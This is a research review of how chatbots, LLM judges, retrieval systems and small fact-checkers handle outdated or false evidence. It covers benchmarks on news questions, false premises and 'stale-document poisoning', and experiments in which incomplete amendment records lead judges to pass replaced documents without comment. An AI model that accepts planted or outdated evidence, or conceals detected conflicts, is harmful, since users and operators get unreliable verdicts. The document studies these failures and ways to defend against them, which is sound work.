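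A cheap model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, graded all the recommendations in the benchmark. It was told what had changed, and it agreed with a human on 199 of 200 answers about deaths and 197 of 200 about offices. This is limited evidence that even a small model can reliably recognise an outdated recommendation when given the missing fact.

### Questions about the day's news

Chatbots do much better on questions that are clearly about recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

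These questions gave the date and asked for a specific detail, such as the host city of peace talks, so the need to search was obvious. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When a chatbot found the right source, it usually gave the right answer.

The multiple-choice format also raised the scores. With search turned off, the models still scored 51% to 61% on questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. They could evidently work out many answers from the wording or from older knowledge. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test, accuracy fell by 11% to 13% for the best systems and by 16% to 17% on average.

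Some errors came from disagreements between sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10% to 12%, answered 10%, and was marked wrong. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% elsewhere. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

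*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, was better suited to finding inconsistent answers because the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions covered subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave old policies or figures as if they still applied. In a handful of cases, their answers were clearly inconsistent.

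Assistants may have kept giving outdated answers because a question about voter ID rules gives less reason to search than one about today's peace talks. The German broadcaster DW found similar errors in an earlier study. One assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and another answer gave Jens Stoltenberg as the head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

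Grading methods can make the same chatbots look accurate or unreliable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That sounds far worse than the results on BBC news, but a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If an answer makes ten statements and each has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

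1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Forum AI also reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, a much broader standard than factual accuracy alone.

### Claims that someone else has made

All of these news tests involve answering questions, but Suzgun and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to checking. They changed a detail in questions about real news so that each question rested on a subtle falsehood. Chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Nobody had asked the chatbots to check the questions, and they might have done better if explicitly asked.

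Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. The chatbot that detected the most false premises, 80%, came second in accuracy. The most accurate one detected only 59% but was better at finding the right source. For a checker, detecting false premises matters more than finding the right answer.

The radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims. They were also less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. So the same underlying technology can perform quite differently in different products.

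The same month, however, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple chatbots gave its staff misinformation when they asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Both findings can be true, since chatbots can debunk most false claims and still repeat some. The claims may also have differed in difficulty. State propaganda often repeats the same stories, so a search is likely to find an existing rebuttal, whereas a new fake image may have nothing written about it.

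Models gave Full Fact misinformation even after it had published articles about the claims, so a missing rebuttal can't explain all the errors. The models might not have searched, or might have overlooked the articles when they did. To know which problem to fix, an operator would need a record of the queries and results, like the one in the common set-up of *BLINDTOCHANGE*.

The study of PolitiFact claims summarised by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center directly tested how well models check claims. Web search alone was not enough. The best macro F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the researchers built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. Because the claims also came from PolitiFact, the summaries probably contained the verdicts that the models were supposed to reach. The result suggests that models can use the right evidence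 when they have it, but for a claim that no fact-checker has examined, a model would have to rely on its own search results.

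## What happens when the retrieved evidence is itself out of date?

A search can return an old page as easily as a new one. Withdrawn medical guidelines and repealed laws stay on the web, and a checker that follows one may reject a correct answer it would have accepted from memory. Language models often follow outdated documents. LLM judges also tend to pass outdated answers when a record of amendments omits a change. Large models do much better if the text states when the old evidence stopped applying, but someone has to supply that information.

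### One old recommendation against a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. Each case has a question, a current answer, a former answer and a short piece of evidence for each answer, usually just a year and a recommended approach. The researchers counted an answer as "poisoned" if the model answered correctly without any document but not after receiving the outdated one.

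They first tested twelve models on medicine without giving them any documents. All twelve scored at least 88% on the 33 long-settled reversals, but their scores on the 87 recent ones ranged from 61% to 90%. The two sets contain different questions, so those about recent reversals may also be harder.

The researchers then gave outdated evidence from all four fields to four open models, and ran a smaller test on GPT-5.5. The main prompt described the evidence as the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge. The table shows the share of correct answers that the outdated evidence overturned.

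| Model | Medicine | Law | Platform policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 54% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 41% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 42% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 41% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 13% (2 of 15) | 11% (2 of 18) |

GPT-5.5 had answered 92% to 100% of the questions in each field correctly on its own, so knowing the right answer did little to protect it from outdated evidence in medicine.

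Much of this effect comes from the prompt, since a model told to follow the evidence is partly just obeying when it follows old evidence. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, old medical evidence overturned 37% of the smaller Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of the smaller Llama model's. Adding the instruction raised those figures to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 probably received the instruction too, so its 74 overturned answers are best read as a warning to operators who tell a checker to trust its sources.

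Telling a checker to ignore its sources would be no better. When six open models received the current medical evidence instead, each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly, including nearly all of those it had got wrong without any evidence.

Most of the models resisted outdated evidence better on software questions, though Llama 3.1 8B resisted it best in law. Ahmed and colleagues give no cause. Software documentation often marks a function as deprecated and names its replacement on the same page, so a model may learn that the old function is obsolete when it learns about the function, whereas a new medical guideline may state only the new advice. Nobody has tested this explanation, and GPT-5.5's software result rests on only 18 questions.

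Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Of 53 questions it could answer unaided, it failed 35 when it was given the old evidence and told to follow it, even though it had labelled that evidence superseded when asked.

### A date is not an expiry date

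The same researchers tested whether models can use dates at all. They took 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old evidence and the same question twice, once with a question date before the change and once with a date after it. It chose between the old answer and the new one. The measure was

gap = share of old answers while the evidence was valid − share of old answers after it had expired

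A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the dates has a gap of 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models switched almost perfectly if the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying. The weak results with dates alone make sense, because a guideline from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, and its age doesn't show whether it has been replaced. To use the date, a model would also need information that the advice had changed and roughly when, which an outdated checker may lack.

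Stating an end date helped the small models much less. Operators who use a small checker may get better results by removing expired documents before the model sees them.

### An amendment record with missing entries

Some publishers record which documents in a collection have replaced others. An operator can give this amendment record to an LLM judge, but such records are often incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how judges handle the missing entries.

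They used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and related advice. The official RFC index lists replacements, so the researchers didn't need anyone to label the right answers. They chose 48 replacements. For each one, they wrote a question that gave the older document's title and asked which document covered that subject on a certain date. Each replacement has four matched items:

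| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, after its replacement | Flag as replaced |
| Control | The successor, on the same date | Pass |
| Date control | The old document, before the successor existed | Pass |
| Decoy | An older document from another pair, which a newer one updated without replacing | Pass |

The three correct answers reveal which judges catch faults for the wrong reasons. In a pilot, Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also wrongly flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, because it objected to old documents regardless of the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms from 43 to 5.

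The judge's input always included the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs it also included a line from the amendment record giving the cited document's status. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the document and gave replacement as the reason.

With the correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as did a simple lookup program that flags every document the record lists as replaced. The researchers then deleted half of the links at random. For the 24 affected faults, the record now listed the replaced document as "in force", so the lookup would catch none of them.

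One of these faults concerns advice on moving mobile networks to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. The question is which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of 1 October 2026. The answer cites RFC 6312, published in July 2011. The prompt also includes RFC 6342, published a month later with the same title and an identical abstract, which is strong evidence that it replaced RFC 6312. It did replace it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 caught the fault from the texts alone. After the researchers added the line "RFC6312: status on 2026-10-01: in_force", both passed the answer without comment. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model from Google, missed the fault with or without that line.

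The pattern was similar across all 24 faults. The table gives the number caught, with false alarms on the 48 decoys in brackets.

| What the judge saw besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 (6) | 23 (8) | 17 (9) | 13 (6) |
| Incomplete record: "in force" | 1 (0) | 9 (0) | 9 (4) | 0 (0) |
| Same record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 11 (5) | 0 (0) |
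| Same record, headed as an unverified note | 18 (4) | 24 (10) | 17 (9) | 2 (1) |
| Same record, with a warning that it omits some replacements | 22 (6) | 23 (8) | 17 (7) | 5 (1) |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The drop happened again when the researchers deleted a second random half of the links, although 12 of the 24 faults were the same as before.

The wording "no replacement recorded" is true even when a link is missing, but judges given that wording still missed most of the cases they had stopped catching. An omission can therefore mislead judges even when the evidence contains no false statement.

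These misses would be hard for an operator to notice. Of the 77 misses with the "in force" line, 75 came with no objection. The researchers thought the judges might lack a way to report a conflict, so they added that option to the list of possible reasons. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. So Gemini had often detected the disagreement between the record and the texts, but its usual replies didn't show it.

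### What the warnings restored

When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught about as many faults as they had from the texts alone. Labelling the record as an unverified note worked as well for GPT-5.5 and Claude, and slightly less well for Gemini. Gemma recovered little. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, probably because it had lost only eight catches.

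The false alarms also returned once the judges had reason to doubt the record, and they flagged almost as many decoys as they had with no record. For the decoys, the record correctly showed that the older document was still in force, and it had previously prevented nearly all of the false alarms. The judges seem to have switched from following the record to following the texts, without weighing the two case by case.

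The texts can also mislead the judges. All the decoys that the judges flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer document, which suggests that the judges treat similarity as a sign that the newer document replaced the older one. Some of these flags are defensible. For example, all four judges flagged RFC 6810, which officially remains in force, but RFC 8210 describes a new version of its protocol.

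In this collection, resemblance between two documents is a good clue that one replaces the other, but it could fail elsewhere, since a contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes. Of the 15 replacements whose titles differed from the originals, GPT-5.5 still caught 13 from the texts alone, but Claude caught only 7 and Gemma 2.

The test has other limits. It covers one collection of technical documents and 48 simple cases in which one document fully replaced another. The judges read abstracts instead of whole documents, and they saw no partial amendments or chains of replacements. The researchers deleted links at random, whereas real records tend to miss particular kinds of change, such as the most recent ones. The commercial judges ran only once on each prompt, so small differences between judges mean little, but Gemini's fall from 23 to 1 is far too large to dismiss.

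Most of the replacements are also years old, so the judges may have learned about some of them in training. In the pilot, hiding the document numbers changed the three commercial judges' catches by at most two out of 24, so these judges don't seem to have relied on remembering the numbers. The experiment therefore mainly tests how a judge weighs conflicting evidence, and much less how it handles events after its training cutoff.

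### Following memory or following the document

These judges deferred to a record too readily, but judges given a falsified answer key often overruled the key. Several experiments suggest why the same kind of model can do both.

Instructions have the largest effect on whether a model follows a retrieved document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence about a film, book or other subject and then asked about it. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. The open models followed it more often, Llama 4 Maverick 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

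A description of the source can work like an instruction. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave small models false claims about the colours of familiar objects. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, followed the claim 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as definite, as in "The grass is definitely purple", and 14% of the time when the prompt called it an unverified rumour. This fits the effect of the "unverified note" heading on the amendment record. Not every expression of confidence has this effect, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

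How well a model knows a fact also matters, particularly if it has already given an answer. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when it saw it before answering. When it answered first and then saw a source that disagreed, it switched on 95% of the obscure facts but only 71% of the well-known ones. This may explain why step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o overrule absurd answer keys more often, since reasoning lets a judge state its own answer before it grades.

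Sun and colleagues found that models relied more on memory as the supplied passage became less plausible. Judges likewise overruled absurd answer keys more often than plausible ones. A judge has little reason to doubt a record that lists an obscure technical document as "in force." Outdated advice may be especially persuasive because it was once correct, and a model has probably read many texts that support it. That would help explain why GPT-5.5 abandoned so many correct answers when given old medical evidence.

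An operator can use these effects, but each has a drawback. Having a checker write down its own answer before it reads the evidence should make it less likely to accept outdated documents, but also less likely to accept new ones, which is the wrong result when the checker's own memory is out of date.

### Ranking and filtering by date

Retrieval systems can try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a fixed rule that scores each document by

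score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that it replaces something

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. With accurate dates, the rule reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law, but 53% to 61% of the answers were still wrong.

The formula suggests one reason. If a collection spans 40 years and the current guideline is four years newer than the old one, recency gives it an advantage of only 0.5 × 4/40 = 0.05. The old guideline still ranks higher if its similarity score is more than 0.10 higher, unless the extra 0.1 changes the order. Giving recency more weight would help here, but it would also raise the ranking of new pages that are irrelevant or wrong. When the researchers supplied incorrect dates, the rule never selected the current document.

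A strict filter, which removes every document whose effective dates don't fit the question, is riskier still, because it discards the right document for good if it misreads one date. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding the right version of a regulation among near-identical ones, scoring each method from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the right documents. Ordinary keyword search scored 0.209, and adding a strict date filter lowered the score to 0.168. With perfect information about dates, the same kind of filter scored 0.332, so filtering by date can help, but mistakes about dates can make the results worse than using no filter.

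Dates can also be hard to interpret. A university may change its graduation rules in 2021 but let students who enrolled earlier follow the old ones, so the old document is still the right one for those students.

Nam and colleagues' own method ranks documents without removing any. It combines similarity S with a measure T of how well the dates fit:

score = (1 − α) × S + α × T

T falls as the date in the question gets further from the period when the rule applied. The weight α is larger when the question names a specific date. This method scored 0.282 and added about two milliseconds per search. A language model wrote the synthetic regulations and questions in Korean, so results on real regulations could differ.

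### Retrieval that keeps every version

Version-aware retrieval stores each version of a document with its period of validity and selects the one that applied on the relevant date. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes such a system, built from 32,436 versions of articles in French tax law. Article 219, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018 and now sets it at 25%. The system searches for the five most relevant articles, then uses the official start and end dates to pick the version of each that applied on the date in the question.

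Eleven models answered 209 questions about past rules. On average, they got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% with the current text of the right article and 98.3% with the version-aware system. The first two scores are low largely because the researchers had dropped questions that any model could answer from memory and kept only one question whose answer still appeared in the current law. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that a system can find the right version almost every time if the publisher supplies reliable dates. Most of the questions named the article, which made the search easier.

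Here the evidence was too new for the question. A fact-checker that sees only today's law might likewise reject a claim such as "the corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018". Keeping only the latest documents is therefore a poor general remedy. Cymbler and colleagues graded the answers with a program that compared the numbers, because an LLM judge might accept a figure from the wrong year that matched its own memory.

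Software documentation seldom has orderly dates. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) uses a language model to identify each document's title and version, then links the versions in order and records what changed between them. When a question names a version, the system searches only that version. On 100 questions about 34 documents, it answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. With Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the scores were 55% and 47%. The smaller model also built the index, so its mistakes may have accumulated.

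The ten hardest questions were about changes that no changelog mentioned, such as when a function disappeared. The best version of the system answered only six of them correctly, while ordinary retrieval and another graph-based system got at most one right.

### A plain lookup beside the judge

Where an amendment record exists, an operator can use an ordinary program to check citations against it and keep the record out of the judge's prompt. The program flags every citation that the record lists as replaced, while the judge looks for other replacements from the texts alone. Shah and colleagues didn't test this combination, but we can work out from their results how it would have done on their items. The program would catch the 24 faults whose links survived, and the judge would add the others it caught from the texts. The table compares this with putting the incomplete record in the prompt.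 It shows catches out of 48, with false alarms on the 48 decoys in brackets.

| Judge | Record in the prompt | Record with a warning | Lookup and judge kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 (0) | 46 (6) | 47 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 (0) | 47 (8) | 47 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 (4) | 41 (7) | 41 (9) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 (0) | 29 (1) | 37 (6) |

For the three commercial judges, separation works about as well as a warning. It helps Gemma more than the warning did, since the warning had little effect on Gemma, but it also causes more false alarms. Separation also shows the operator where the judge and the record differ, so a person can look at those cases.

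That review is more useful when the record is less complete. With half the links missing, Gemini's disagreements with the record would include 23 real faults and 6 false alarms. With only one link in twenty missing, its disagreements on the same 48 faults and 48 decoys would include about 2 real faults and still 6 false alarms. An operator with a nearly complete record might reasonably rely on the lookup alone and have the reviewers fill the record's gaps instead.

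A record can also contain links that are wrong. Shah and colleagues first developed their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power. They had no existing record for these rules, so an AI system extracted 186 links from the documents. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 34 links, and five described no change. A lookup in that record could reject citations of rules that still apply, and it would repeat the mistake until someone corrected the entry.

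## Do small supervised checkers stay accurate for longer?

Small models contain little information about recent events, but a small checker may not need it. If the checker only decides whether a document supports a claim (grounded checking), its operator can keep it current by changing the documents. This argument is sensible and some results fit it, but no one appears to have tested it by running the same unchanged checker on progressively newer material.

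The argument has three steps:

1. When a fact changes, the operator replaces the old document with a new one.
2. Training taught the checker to compare texts, and that skill doesn't depend on the fact that changed.
3. The checker can therefore judge the new fact correctly with its old weights.

This works only if the document is current and contains enough to settle the claim, and if the checker can interpret the words in it. A small model might have an advantage because it has less knowledge that could override the document. That is speculative, though, since small judges did not reliably follow a swapped answer key better than large ones.

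### Training MiniCheck to compare texts

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained three small grounded checkers on labelled examples. Collections of real errors were too small for training, so they had GPT-4 write most of the examples they needed. One of their two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
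3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out. If the fact no longer follows, this version becomes an example of a document that does not support the claim.

The two documents are nearly alike, so the model can't succeed just by looking for shared words. The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers remove sentences from that part one at a time to see which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text.

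Together the methods produced about 14,000 examples. For two of the three models, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an existing collection of difficult inference problems. ANLI has separate labels for claims that a text contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. They merged these labels into "unsupported", so MiniCheck gives the same verdict to a claim the document refutes and a claim it never mentions.

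For a document D and a claim c, the model produces a score M(D, c) between 0 and 1. If there are several documents, the highest score counts:

claim supported if max over j of M(Dⱼ, c) > 0.5

In 2024, the largest of the three models, with 770 million parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Running the test of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4. The same base model trained on ANLI alone scored 61.4%, so adding the synthetic examples raised balanced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points.

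Some results are weaker than the average suggests. On answers to questions written by experts, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2%, not far above guessing. The training data was all in English, and the tests didn't require a model to combine evidence from different documents. The main results are broken down by dataset, not by date, so they don't show how the checker's accuracy changes over time.

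### One rule change, with and without the old document

Since January 2025, German law has accepted an email instead of a signed letter for objecting to the termination of a lease. This change illustrates how the argument can succeed or fail. The table gives invented scores that a checker like MiniCheck might produce for two claims.

| Documents supplied | "An email is enough" | "The tenant must sign" |
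|---|---|---|
| December 2024: old rule | 0.05, rejects | 0.95, accepts |
| January 2025: new rule | 0.95, accepts | 0.05, rejects |
| January 2025: both rules | 0.95, accepts | 0.95, accepts |

The checker gets every verdict right in the first two rows, with the same weights in both. In the last row, the operator has added the new rule without removing the old one, and the checker accepts the outdated claim because one supporting document is enough. Taking the highest score makes sense when any of several documents might contain the evidence, but it also means the checker can still accept an old claim if one outdated page remains.

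An operator can reduce this risk by giving each claim a date. *PASS-FC* (2025), a fact-checking system, attaches a time span to every claim before it searches. If the wording gives no clue about time, the system uses the date of verification. "The tenant must sign" then becomes a claim about a particular day, so the operator can select the rule that applied that day.

Models can still get dates wrong when they have the right document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on documents that change over time. With the correct document in the prompt, the models rejected false premises that they otherwise accepted. Their main remaining error was getting the substance right but the date wrong, which happened about 10% of the time.

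### Words the checker doesn't know and facts the document omits

Suppose the new German rule requires the objection to be in "text form" without explaining that this legal term covers email. A checker that hasn't learned the term may reject the claim that an email is enough, even when it is given the current rule. Matching a new name that appears in both the document and the claim is probably easier, since even the older models that Lazaridou and colleagues tested could copy a new word from earlier in an article. The operator could add a definition to the document, but would first have to notice that the checker needs one.

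A document can also be current and clear but contain no information about the claim. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark of news claims, includes a version that supplies only the evidence available three days before an event. In that version, the correct label for 3,533 of the 4,222 claims is "ambiguous". MiniCheck has no such label and would have to label these claims unsupported, including those that turned out to be true.

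Later checkers have kept this design. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses a model to write plausible claims that can't be verified from the document, then labels them as a type of hallucination in its training data. This label is correct for grounded checking, but an operator who reads "unsupported" as "false" will raise false alarms about new facts.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used MiniCheck to grade short biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia pages, on the stated assumption that each page contained all the relevant information. Under that assumption, a true statement about something the subject did after the page was saved counts as an error.

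### ClaimCheck and evidence from before the claim

A small model can also find its own documents. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a fact-checker built around Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. The model writes search queries, summarises the pages it finds, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and then gives a verdict. The researchers prompted the model but did not train it for the task, so we can learn more from their results about fresh evidence than about supervised training.

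On 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional organisations had checked, ClaimCheck was right 76.4% of the time and GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search 74.6%, a difference of nine claims. From memory alone, Qwen3-4B scored 52.0% and GPT-4o 53.2%, both below the 61% that a checker would have scored by labelling every claim "refuted".

Putta and colleagues accepted only pages published before the recorded date of each claim. Without that limit, a search could find the professional fact-check that supplied the right label, which the model could simply copy. They couldn't impose the limit on GPT-4o's search, which often retrieved such articles, so the comparison probably overstates GPT-4o's performance. A date limit also stops later events from making a claim look false when it was true at the time. A deployed checker needs a more flexible rule, because a claim about the present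 needs to be checked against the newest evidence available.

Several of the paper's other comparisons used only 100 claims:

- A version with 32 billion parameters scored 76.0%.
- A version using OpenAI's o4-mini scored 67.0%, perhaps because the researchers had written the prompts for Qwen models.
- The 4-billion version scored 75.0% when it reasoned at every stage and 54.0% when it didn't reason at all.

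With 100 claims, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between reasoning and not reasoning is too large to be luck, but the test is too small to rule out an advantage for the larger Qwen model.

Other small models have made much worse use of evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the PolitiFact study that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center summarised, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The summaries supplied to the models contained the verdicts, and the right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time. Even so, Llama 3.2 3B reached a macro F1 of only 0.38, compared with 0.90 for the best model.

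Neither study establishes how the accuracy of small checkers changes over time. ClaimCheck's model, Qwen3, dates from 2025 and the AVeriTeC dataset from 2023, so the model was newer than every claim it judged.

### Why MiniCheck did badly in PremiseCheck

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tried MiniCheck on a different job, finding factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. In its system, GPT-5.5 rewrites each review comment as a few explicit premises without reading the reviewed paper. A cheaper model then checks each premise against the paper, and the comment receives the lowest of its premises' scores.

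The system had an AUC of 63.0 on reviews of language-processing papers when it used a commercial model called Jev as the verifier. The AUC fell to 54.0, close to the 50 expected from guessing, with MiniCheck-7B, a larger member of the MiniCheck family.

The cause was false alarms on correct premises. Leaving aside premises about something missing from the paper, MiniCheck-7B gave 25.5% of them a score below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Since the lowest premise decides, the false alarms accumulate. A comment has about 3.3 premises on average. If low scores were independent and equally common on all premises, the share of comments with at least one would be

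- MiniCheck-7B: 1 − (1 − 0.255)^3.3 ≈ 62%
- Jev: 1 − (1 − 0.112)^3.3 ≈ 32%

Only 4.8% of the comments actually contained a factual error, so almost all of these flags would be wrong.

MiniCheck's training labels probably cause part of the problem. Song and colleagues found that asking Jev whether the paper *supports* a premise penalises details the paper doesn't mention. When they instead asked in eight ways whether the paper *contradicts* the premise, and used GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning to write the premises, Jev's AUC rose from 63.1 to 67.6. MiniCheck doesn't take a question as input, so an operator can't make the same change. Some premises depended on general knowledge that no single paper would contain. Giving those premises to Jev recovered only 2.8 points, so most of MiniCheck's errors had other causes.

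MiniCheck-7B did better, at 59.5, when it scored each comment whole. This fits earlier evidence that splitting claims can hurt accuracy. In the original MiniCheck tests, splitting lowered the best model's accuracy by 1.4 points. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence, and that repeating the same evidence for every part often made results worse. PremiseCheck repeats evidence in this way, since it checks every premise about the paper against the same text.

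These results are a reason for caution when using a small checker on a new task. They don't show that MiniCheck became less accurate with age, because the experiment didn't compare older papers with newer ones.

### No test of an unchanged checker over time

We found no study that kept a small grounded checker's weights fixed and measured its accuracy on progressively newer documents. The closest is *LiveFact*, which tested eight open models on claims from November 2025 and again on claims from December, with evidence supplied, and found that their ranking held. But a month is very short, and a ranking can stay the same while every model gets worse. The eight were also general models, and the best of them had 235 billion parameters.

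DeVerna and colleagues found that scores varied little with the year of the claim and that retrieval mattered far more. But the evidence they gave the models included the verdicts, which made the task unusually easy. An experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues provides better support. In it, a missing year of training made no difference once the model had the article, but the task was question answering.

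The idea that small grounded checkers age more slowly rests on argument and still needs testing. A test would be fairly easy to run because Tang and colleagues released their models. Researchers could run the 2024 version on documents from each half-year since then and compare it with a newly trained copy. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes how to make test material from any collection of documents by having language models write supported claims and then introduce errors. People would still need to check a sample, since the models writing the claims could also get new terms wrong.

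### Safety classifiers that read the rules

A similar argument applies to safety classifiers that read a written policy, since the operator can change a rule by editing the text. *CourtGuard* (2026) replaced a general safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and reached 90% accuracy without further training. However, the underlying model had probably seen Wikipedia's policy in training, since it is old and public, so a newly written rule would be a harder test.

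A classifier may not follow a new rule placed in its prompt. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, attributes this to classifiers learning fixed links between kinds of content and labels. The researchers trained their classifier on the same content under different rules. For example, adding an exemption to a rule might change a message's label from unsafe to safe. On tests with changing rules, their classifier was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, but it still got about one verdict in four wrong.

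Specialised training can also make a classifier less adaptable. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of 1,000, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it is based on scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

General models did better when the rules spelled out what counts as a violation and what is exempt. The added detail roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, and Gemini's precision and recall imply that it caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others.

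OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are not small, at 20 and 120 billion parameters. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger one was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI warns in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that the models can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. It recommends models that read a policy when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier and can tolerate some delay, as is often the case with new harms.

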